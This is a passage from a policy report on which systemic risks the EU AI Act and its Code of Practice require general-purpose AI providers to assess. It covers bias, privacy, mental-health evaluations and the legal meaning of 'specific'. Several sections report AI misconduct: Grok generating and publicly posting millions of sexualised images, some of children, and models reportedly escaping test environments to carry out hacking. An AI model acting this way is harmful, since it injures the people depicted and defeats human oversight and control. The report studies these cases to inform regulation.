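CDT Europe also objected to limiting the risk to "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. General-purpose models are likely to be used so widely that any bias may become large-scale, and a size threshold could lead developers to neglect small minorities. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person. It also proposed adding invasions of privacy, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

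The usual reply, that these harms predate frontier models, is true of bias but less so of privacy. CDT Europe pointed to research showing that models memorise significantly more of their training data as their capacity grows, and some of that data is personal. If larger models can repeat more private details, part of the privacy risk increases with capability, and a developer can test for it before release by trying to extract such details.

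Many experts also think that assessment before release would help with bias. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk, one of which was harmful bias and discrimination. For each kind, between 70% and 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would effectively reduce it. The survey measured opinion and assumed that the law would require the measures and companies would carry them out well. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry.

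#### Sexualised images made with Grok

One of CDT Europe's warnings came true about a year later. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini.

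*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. The reporters used one AI model to identify women and another to identify sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

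The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, used a broader definition that included men and children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images, classified about 65% as sexualised, and found 101 sexualised images of children. Extrapolating from the sample, it estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexualised images, including over 23,000 of children.

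The estimate of 23,000 is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. But the sample's definition also included people in swimwear or underwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse, though even a much smaller number would be very serious.

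A developer could have discovered the ability before release. Testers could have asked Grok to undress consenting adults in photographs and counted how often it complied. Tests involving children need more care, because making such an image can itself be a crime, but testers can check whether a model refuses the request without producing a realistic picture. xAI could also have run the kind of test that Reuters ran after X announced restrictions in January. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the person had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

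xAI may not have had many people to run it. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. X had also published three annual reports on the risks of its platform without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It also covers whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment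 of Grok's functions before introducing them. As of 3 December 2026 the Commission had not announced an outcome.

The investigation concerns a platform, and a defender of the short list could say that the harm is a platform problem. Tools for making such images had existed for years. According to Conger and colleagues, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's ability to undress people in photographs would therefore probably add little risk under Brundage and Ball's marginal-risk test. Grok differed mainly in its reach. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said that no earlier tool had been as widely distributed, as easy to use or as integrated into a large platform.

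But reach was unusually easy to foresee in this case. xAI owned X, so the same company built the chatbot, decided to have it post images publicly and knew how many people might see them. It couldn't have known how many users would join in after Musk's post, but it could have limited the function from the start. When X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, the number of images dropped sharply. The argument that a developer can't observe reach in a model is much weaker for a company that also controls the product.

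The EU has since addressed these images through the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, Help Net Security reports. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when the EU could enforce its existing rules more vigorously.

Listing abuse images as a risk would also have drawbacks. CDT Europe favoured listing them but warned that careless filtering could block sex education material and make models worse at harmless tasks. A good test would therefore also measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests.

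Some of CDT Europe's comments have held up better than others. It also argued that current or imminent models showed no clear sign of adding significantly to existing cyber risks, which is hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face. The Grok images are a strong reason to look beyond the four risks, but not to drop cyber offence.

### Harms that appear with use

Testers can detect a biased answer immediately, but emotional dependence develops over weeks or months, and a single reply that encourages it may look kind. OpenAI has published some of the best figures on how often signs of such problems appear in actual use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contained signs of three problems. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users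 discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, so the percentages correspond to large numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

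Some people are counted in more than one row. More importantly, these figures don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. As OpenAI notes, every society includes people in distress, and some of them will inevitably use a product with so many users. A person who writes about suicide may leave the conversation safer or in greater danger. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, and follow both groups over time.

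Detecting rare conversations is also difficult. Suppose 1,500 people in a million show signs of suicidal intent. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 1,200 correct cases and about 1,000 false ones. Unless the developer corrected for these errors, it would estimate a rate of about 0.22% when the true rate was 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

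#### Tests that came after release

OpenAI had already admitted in 2025 that its systems sometimes failed in sensitive situations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* named long conversations as one place where the company needed stronger safeguards. That autumn OpenAI built two new sets of tests, one for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT and one for bad replies to users who may be delusional, psychotic or manic.

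OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how two versions of ChatGPT's default model did on these tests. OpenAI had released the first version in August, before the tests existed, and tested it afterwards. The second version, from 3 October, followed work with more than 170 mental-health experts. The last two columns compare the fall in failures on the tests with the fall OpenAI estimated in real conversations.

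| Test | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | about 80% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August figures don't mean that nearly three quarters of real conversations about delusions went wrong. The scores are useful for comparing versions of a model but less useful for predicting what will happen to users, because failures fell considerably more on the tests than in OpenAI's estimates of real use. For self-harm, however, failures fell less on OpenAI's two existing test sets (a little under half) than in real use (an estimated 65%).

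Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They still judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, an earlier model, in difficult conversations.

OpenAI has since made both tests part of its safety review before release, starting with GPT-5.1, according to its *GPT-5 system card addendum*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company now also tests on challenging requests drawn from real conversations, including severe situations in which the danger becomes clear only from the wider context.

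A harm can become partly testable after people have discovered it. Limiting the list to risks with a formal evaluation would have excluded emotional reliance in August 2025 but might have included it by November, because OpenAI had looked for the problem. Neither people nor the models had changed much between those months. This limit would also give developers a reason not to build tests, since a harm without a test would stay off the list.

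Still, the new tests cover what a model writes, so they can miss dependence in the person using it. A model could give an acceptable reply every time while someone spends six hours a night with it and stops seeing friends. A defender of the short list could add that much of this depends on the product, such as whether it remembers past conversations or suggests taking a break. OpenAI relied partly on product measures, including reminders to take breaks and easier access to crisis hotlines.

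### Why a clean test can miss thousands of cases

Even a well-designed test can miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 0.99999, so the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen test conversations all go well is

0.99999^3,000 ≈ 0.97

The developer therefore has a 97% chance of seeing no failure at all. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, about 10,000 of them will contain the dangerous reply. More testing helps, but slowly:

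| Test conversations | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Automated tests can reach 300,000 conversations, but a person or a program also has to recognise the one bad reply among them. If a developer tests only 3,000 conversations and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That limit still allows up to a million failures in a billion conversations.

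Developers avoid this problem by choosing difficult cases to test, as OpenAI did. Suppose all the dangerous replies occur in the 1 in 1,000 conversations that involve people who are losing touch with reality. The failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 100. A test of 3,000 of them would produce about 30 failures, and the chance of seeing none would be practically zero.

This works only if the developer already knows which conversations are dangerous. It must also know how common they are before it can estimate from 30 failures in a test that there would be 10,000 in the world, and it learns their frequency mainly from people using the model. For a new kind of product, it may have to guess both.

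The same arithmetic applies to the four specified risks, since a model could help with a cyberattack in only 1 of 100,000 attempts. But someone looking for a way to misuse a model will try many different requests, as a tester does, so tests with difficult cases imitate that danger fairly well. They are less like the situation of a distressed user, who may run into a failure without looking for one.

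Large numbers alone don't make a harm systemic either. If the 10,000 dangerous replies replaced 50,000 equally dangerous ones that people would otherwise have found on internet forums, the model would have reduced the harm. The arithmetic shows only that a model can get good results before release and many people can still be injured afterwards.

### Harms with no single model behind them

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, proposed additions to the first draft, mostly about harms to the economy and society. They included the loss of jobs and skills, large-scale unfair competition, environmental damage and loss of human agency. ALLAI also worried about providers becoming "too big to fail", meaning that so many others depend on them that a government can hardly let them collapse.

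A developer can't find most of the harms a short list leaves out by examining its own model. Suppose five companies each sell a model that can do bookkeeping, and employers use these models to replace 100,000 bookkeepers. If any one company had held its model back, employers would have bought from the other four and replaced the same number of people. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its own model caused no additional job losses, even though the five models together caused 100,000.

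ALLAI also wanted the Code to count many businesses' reliance on a few similar models as a source of risk. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals uses a different system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. About ten hospitals will have a failure in a typical year, and nearby hospitals can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model, and it has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops them all, the average is still ten failures a year. But most years will have none, and about once a century all the hospitals will fail at once, leaving none to take the patients.

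The model's developer would measure the same 1% in both situations. It might know its market share fairly well, but it can't tell from that alone whether a hospital would cope without its product.

The case for leaving these harms off a list of risks for individual providers is stronger than the case for leaving off bias or dependence. A company can retrain a model that marks down foreign names, but retraining can't do much about unemployment without making the model worse at useful work, and the savings from cheaper bookkeeping may benefit many other people. Governments have more suitable tools, such as competition law, taxes and support for people who lose their jobs.

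Harms with many causes can be large even if every provider's share looks negligible, so assessing each provider separately can miss them. Providers have information that governments lack, such as which tasks their customers are automating. Hugging Face suggested that developers should act mainly as sources of timely and reliable information for independent researchers. For these harms, that is probably more useful than asking each company to estimate its own contribution to unemployment.

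### Dangerous models that are not "general"

Adding harms to the list would not help with a model to which the list doesn't apply. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A researcher enters what is known about the desired protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help people develop vaccines and treatments, but possibly also biological weapons.

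Qureshi and colleagues divided the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They relied on the model's documentation, ran no experiments, and acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

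If the danger is real, it falls under CBRN, the least disputed kind of risk on the short list. But only providers of general-purpose models have to assess systemic risks, and it is unclear whether ESM3 is one. The Act requires "significant generality" without defining it. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale. This points towards including ESM3, whose smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters.

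However, the language requirement in the Commission's guidelines suggests that ESM3 is not general-purpose. The Commission justifies the requirement by saying that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more widely than any other kind of output. The guidelines also give models of the weather or physical systems as examples of models that are not general. ESM3 can perform many tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and it doesn't use human language.

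Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, about ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. This is probably a mistake. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion units they mention, would need only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better.

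The correction matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while the two larger versions are available only through the company's interface, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could drop the language requirement from its guidelines, but the downloadable version would probably still fall below the computation threshold.

They propose three other remedies. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose, but this would take years. The EU could add biological models to its export controls, although these would not stop someone inside the EU. Or the Commission could use its power to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the input and output types to consider, but the Commission would first have to accept that a model can be general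 while working only with proteins.

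## Does the AI Act permit a short list?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a harm can be serious and easy to test for and still fall outside a provider's duties. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice and the lawmakers who negotiated the Act disagree about how much these words exclude. For example, a provider may leave out hiring bias that older models show just as strongly if the drafters are right, but has to assess it if the lawmakers are right.

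### The drafters' reading

The drafters cut the compulsory list to four risks in March 2025. In notes to the third draft of the European Commission's Code, they explained that they wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They applied the same condition to any further risk a company might identify, so the Code excluded any harm that weaker models cause just as readily, however large.

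They explained their legal reasoning in July 2025, in the statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final chapter. They called this link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition, and said it was why they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. To keep the number that small, they suggested that the Commission could update the computation threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, use criteria other than computation, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

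A higher threshold would reduce the number of models with extra duties, while the announcement would reduce the number of risks each provider has to assess. The drafters presented both as ways of limiting the duties to the frontier, but a rule that covers very few models can still require their providers to assess many risks.

The drafters still have a good argument from the Act's wording, because the legislators would not have needed the word "specific" if every large-scale risk from a covered model were systemic.

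### The lawmakers' letter

Later in March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They argued that the draft confused the test for deciding which models the extra duties cover with the question of which risks their providers must assess.

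In their view, a model enters the class because of its capabilities or reach. Its provider must then assess any systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without a further test of whether each risk is significant enough. They compared this with the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules apply to platforms because of their size and require them to assess a broad set of risks.

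The lawmakers also complained that the draft made the assessment of risks to rights and democracy entirely voluntary. They exaggerated, because a company had to add any such risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the company itself decided whether a risk met those conditions.

A bigger weakness is that the letter quotes the definition's wording on health, safety and rights but does not discuss the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Judges normally start from the text of a law and would probably give limited weight to what its negotiators later say they intended.

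The Commission's power to designate a model because of its reach gives the lawmakers better support. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), co-written by Caroli, who had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, uses the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, training R1 took too little computation to reach the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its many users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and done nothing about the model's bias or its use for disinformation.

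This would be odd, because the Commission would designate a model for how many people use it, yet the company would not have to assess the harms that come from that wide use. If the model had no high-impact capabilities, it could have no risks specific to them, and the designation would achieve almost nothing. Courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

One could reply that such a case would be rare, because Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues themselves describe R1 as about as powerful as some of those models. Still, "impact" must add something to "capabilities", just as "specific" must exclude something.

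### Whether a code can narrow a law

The lawmakers also objected that a code of practice may not reinterpret and narrow a law that the Parliament and the Council had agreed. They cited EU Court of Justice rulings that only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a subject.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers relied on a similar principle to criticize the draft from the opposite side in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He argued that the Commission may not amend or supplement the Act when it approves a code, and that the draft added duties the Act doesn't contain. His main example was the requirement to use outside evaluators before release, since the Act mentions adversarial testing but not independent assessment. He expected the Court to treat the Code as part of EU law, as it already treats the technical standards that companies use to show compliance.

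If this principle is right, the drafters could neither remove a systemic risk from the Act nor add a new duty to it. But the principle doesn't settle what the Act already contains. If Article 3(65) never covered ordinary hiring bias, the drafters didn't narrow the Act by leaving it out.

As a safeguard, the third draft would also have had signatories recognise that a gap in the Code does not free them from their responsibility to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the legal duty would have stayed as broad as before. But in practice, a company that has done everything in the Code has little reason to look further, and Ebers expected the Code to influence how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act.

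### A second condition, and bias that grows with scale

CDT objected that the drafters had added a second test. After a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, someone also has to show that each risk comes from the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thought crossing the threshold should be enough, because recital 111 describes thresholds as "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the systemic risks associated with them.

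CDT found further support elsewhere in the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own rules if a technical standard does not sufficiently address those rights. CDT found it hard to see why neglecting rights should be a reason to reject a standard but not a code.

These provisions show that the legislators cared about rights, but not that every risk to rights is systemic. A company can have a duty to report discrimination after it happens without having a duty to search for it beforehand. The second condition also comes from the Act's definition, so CDT is partly objecting to the law itself.

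CDT's other argument holds even if the drafters are right about the definition. It cited research on African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If a bias becomes stronger as models grow, it is at least partly specific to the most capable ones.

Other research, on model size and bias, has produced mixed results, according to a review in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Some training methods reduce explicit bias, such as openly prejudiced statements, in larger models. Implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations and choices, seems to increase with size in two model families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. Another large comparison found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context.

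Most of these studies concern models much older than those of 2026, so a provider would have to test its new model to find out whether it is more biased than its predecessors. This is awkward for the drafters' reading, because the provider may need to measure the bias before it can properly conclude that it has no duty to assess it.

### Three meanings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues offer the most careful analysis of the disputed word. They distinguish three possible meanings, which lead to very different lists:

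| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Help with cyberattacks | Hiring bias as strong as in older models | False answers that become rarer as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of risk | Excluded, because older models can also help attackers | Excluded | Excluded |
| The level of risk | Included, if new models help much more | Excluded, unless wider use counts | Probably excluded, unless wider use or more convincing errors count |
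| Nothing, because the risk need only come from abilities that these models have | Included | Included | Included |

If the type of risk had to be new, the Code would lose most of its own compulsory list. The third meaning would come close to what the lawmakers want. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the second meaning fits the current law best. Article 3(2) defines risk by probability and severity, which are matters of degree, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. The Act also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation, which would make little sense if the term included ordinary abilities such as writing text.

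The second meaning is close to the drafters' position, but it doesn't settle the hiring case. Suppose an old model and a new one both wrongly reject 6 of every 100 applicants with foreign names. If each screens 100,000 such applicants a year, each wrongly rejects 6,000, and the new model poses no more risk than the old one. But employers might use the new model to screen a million of them because it is better at the rest of the job. It would then wrongly reject 60,000, and the risk would be ten times as high.

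Hacker and colleagues argue that advanced models spread discrimination further because more organisations adopt them and people trust them more. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the current Act. On this view, a provider that accepts the drafters' general approach would still have to assess hiring bias.

However, the word "specific" excludes much less if wider use counts. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way to include false answers, partly because these become rarer as models improve, and they cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the newer GPT-4. But at those rates, GPT-4 gives more false answers in total if people ask it more than about 1.4 times as many questions. If wider use counts for discrimination, it should presumably count for false answers too.

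The second meaning can also cover harms that the drafters left off their list. Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental damage qualifies, because the most advanced models use disproportionately more energy and water than simpler ones.

The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. If this meant only economic impact, many rights violations would be hard to include. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights that EU law guarantees within it. Hiring bias could qualify under either reading, since it also keeps employers from finding the best candidates.

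Legal scholars who share the lawmakers' aim recommend amending the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the criteria that determine which models have extra duties. The lawmakers believe that the Act already separates the two, and claim that the text is "crystal clear". The scholars' view that an amendment is necessary counts against that claim.

### Do other laws cover the rest?

The drafters did not rely only on the definition. They described some of the risks they had removed as serious, but thought that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of dominant online platforms. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

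| Law | What it offers | Gap that CDT sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Providers of systems for sensitive uses must manage risks to rights and check their data for bias | Many products built on a general-purpose model are not high-risk, and the duties mostly miss a developer that supplies only the model |
| GDPR | Developers must limit their use of personal data and assess some risks to privacy | Authorities decide case by case whether the law applies to a trained model |
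| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines must assess risks to fundamental rights | It covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | The Commission can regulate the main services of designated "gatekeepers" | It requires no assessment of risks to rights, and some model developers are not gatekeepers |

Hiring is one of the better cases for the drafters, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. A firm selling a screening product could respond to bias in somebody else's model by removing applicants' names before the model reads their applications, or by switching to another model. CDT was therefore too pessimistic when it argued that, even in hiring, such a firm can't repair the bias. But the firm could not easily hide everything that suggests a foreign background, such as a university or a style of writing.

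The firm also has no duty to do any of this yet. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay has weakened the drafters' argument that these rules would deal with hiring bias.

The gap may be permanent for chatbots. Hacker and colleagues point out that many typical chatbots do not fall into any high-risk category, so the rules on high-risk systems would not require their providers to assess false answers. Those rules also would not require providers to assess emotional dependence on a chatbot that has no high-risk use.

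The DSA is a better fit for harms that spread on large platforms. It lists non-discrimination among the rights that platforms must consider, and it is not limited to risks from the most advanced technology. So the Commission could investigate X over Grok's sexualised images without first asking whether the risk was specific to frontier models. But X could come under the DSA because it is a very large platform, and the law would not cover a company that only sells access to its model.

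Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a company whose model is part of a very large platform is presumed to have met its AI Act duties if it meets those of the DSA, unless significant risks that the DSA does not cover emerge. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the platform's assessment considers how the model and the platform worsen each other's risks. An early analysis cited by CDT found that platforms had focused more on what their users do than on the design of their own services.

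In their July 2025 statement, the drafters also called for better protection of employees who report dangers from AI, and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission had opened one by August 2026.

#### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Legislators addressed these harms by adding the prohibition through the AI Omnibus, without changing the definition of systemic risk.

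A separate ban has the major advantage here of applying to any model, however weak. Many "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, run on image models far less capable than frontier models. The providers of those models have no duty to assess systemic risks, so adding the harm to the Code's list would have done nothing about these apps. With a ban, nobody has to decide whether the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities.

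Its main disadvantage is that legislators have to recognise a harm before they can ban it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues warned about such apps in March 2025. Grok's images spread across X nine months later, and the ban took effect about eleven months after that. A provider that had assessed the risk before release could have prevented much of the harm in the meantime.

A ban on finished systems also does little about the material that goes into a model. Researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public collection of training images, only because outsiders could search it. Most developers keep their training data secret, so they are often the only people who can check it, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue. The ban gives them a good reason to check, but a duty to assess the risk would also require them to show what they found.

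### Do rights harms arise only in products?

The drafters gave further reasons for the short list in their explainer to the third draft. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to Virkkunen from a group of organisations and academics, replied to those reasons. Harris and CDT Europe, where Lazaro Cabrera works, both signed the letter, so these critics are not wholly independent of one another.

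One of the drafters' reasons was that harms to rights appear more clearly in finished products than in models, so the companies that make the products should deal with those harms. A model that writes prejudiced text doesn't harm job applicants until an employer uses it for hiring, and the maker of the hiring product knows much more about that use than the model's developer does.

5Rights Foundation replied that these risks also depend on how a developer trains and adjusts its model, and that the Act gives model developers a particular responsibility because so many products use their models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check for safety instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one. The comparison is imperfect because regulators also approve complete vehicles, but it makes sense to correct a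 shared fault once, in the model, instead of asking thousands of product makers to work around it.

Product makers may also lack the information they need. CDT noted that under the third draft, developers had to document how they detect bias in their training data but did not have to share that documentation with the companies building on their models. A firm that sells a hiring product would then be responsible for bias it did not cause and might have trouble finding.

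The drafters did not apply their argument consistently. In the third draft, they defined harmful manipulation partly by what a model enables "when integrated into an AI system", and kept it on the compulsory list. In the final Code, they also told providers to consider the software that others may build their models into, as far as providers can foresee it. If a provider can foresee how a product might use its model to manipulate people, it can probably also foresee that an employer might use the model to rank applicants.

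### Do company frameworks justify the choice?

The drafters also wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" (from their explainer, as quoted by 5Rights Foundation) by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. A company can then adapt its existing tests and use its existing staff, and it is more likely to sign a voluntary code if the work is familiar.

5Rights Foundation replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited aimed to address human rights and child abuse material in a meaningful way. Companies had written these frameworks mainly to address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the drafters take their list from such documents, they will leave out harms because companies have not chosen to work on them, and those choices are a poor guide to what the law requires.

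But the drafters did not always follow the companies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, but the drafters kept harmful manipulation in the final Code three months later. OpenAI then had to write a separate policy to cover it. Companies can evidently add a risk to their procedures when the Code requires it, even if their methods for measuring it are still poor.

The critics also cited international agreements, which the Act requires the drafters to take into account. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the legislators took recital 110 almost entirely from the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in the Hiroshima process, which mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. This is good evidence that the legislators had such harms in mind when they explained systemic risk. But a recital can't override the definition in an article, and the word "specific"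 in that definition has no equivalent in the Hiroshima code.

### What the final text conceded

In July 2025 the drafters gave the critics part of what they wanted by requiring companies to search for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the drafters did not accept the lawmakers' reading of Article 3(65), and a risk found in this search must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

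In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) called the result an acceptable compromise. They welcomed the removal of the risk ranking and wrote that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. The second claim is too strong, because companies must define measurable tiers for the four named risks but not always for others. They also regretted that the drafters had removed whistleblower protection, and they want the next review, due by 2027, to add risks such as discrimination to the list.

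By their account, many civil-society groups still thought the Code left companies too much freedom, while some experts thought it demanded more than the Act. Hacker and colleagues also describe the Code as a compromise, but doubt that providers or the AI Office will pay much attention to discrimination when the text so clearly emphasizes the other four risks.

### The Commission's position

When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its description of the duties went beyond the four named risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes risks of large-scale harm "such as" CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so even these five are examples.

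This wording is closer to the lawmakers' letter than to the statement the drafters had requested a year earlier. But it comes from a news announcement and is compatible with both readings, because a threat to fundamental rights can also be systemic under the drafters' reading if it is specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give some support to the drafters' reading. According to Hacker and colleagues, the guidelines rest on the assumption that high-impact capabilities are particular to the most advanced models and exclude general abilities such as producing text.

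*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the Code's second draft, argues that ambiguities like this one give the AI Office considerable discretion. The Office could ask a provider why it left out hiring bias, or accept the provider's explanation without deciding what "specific" means.

As of early December 2026, no court ruling or Commission decision appears to have settled whether the Act permits a short list. The rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 cover enforcement procedure, such as how the Commission gets access to a model (Sorainen, 2026). The Commission reportedly plans proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but these are unlikely to settle the question either, because both concern hacking by models that escaped their test environments, which counts as a systemic risk on either side's reading of the Act.

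A court would probably rule on this question only if a provider left out a risk to rights, the Commission penalised the provider, and the provider challenged the decision. That could take years. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). SaferAI, one of the organisations urging the Commission to use its new powers early, suggested that it could start with cyber risks.

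## How do other AI laws draw narrower categories of risk?

California, New York and Illinois have avoided the argument over the word "specific" by writing numbers into their definitions. Each state has passed a law on "catastrophic risk" from the most powerful models. The term roughly covers a single incident in which a model contributes, in one of three ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion worth of property. These definitions are much narrower than the EU's, but they don't depend on what a developer can measure before release.

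### SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner

An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, came closer to a rule about measurable abilities. Its requirements depended on whether a developer could reasonably rule out, with a margin for safety, that its model had a "hazardous capability". An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that this meant an ability to enable certain very large harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. Brundage and Ball's tests of observability and marginal risk, from later that year, are quite similar.

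The bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom dealt with "critical harm" instead. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database copy of the bill, lists four kinds of harm that a model might cause or materially enable:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
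- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would commit a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

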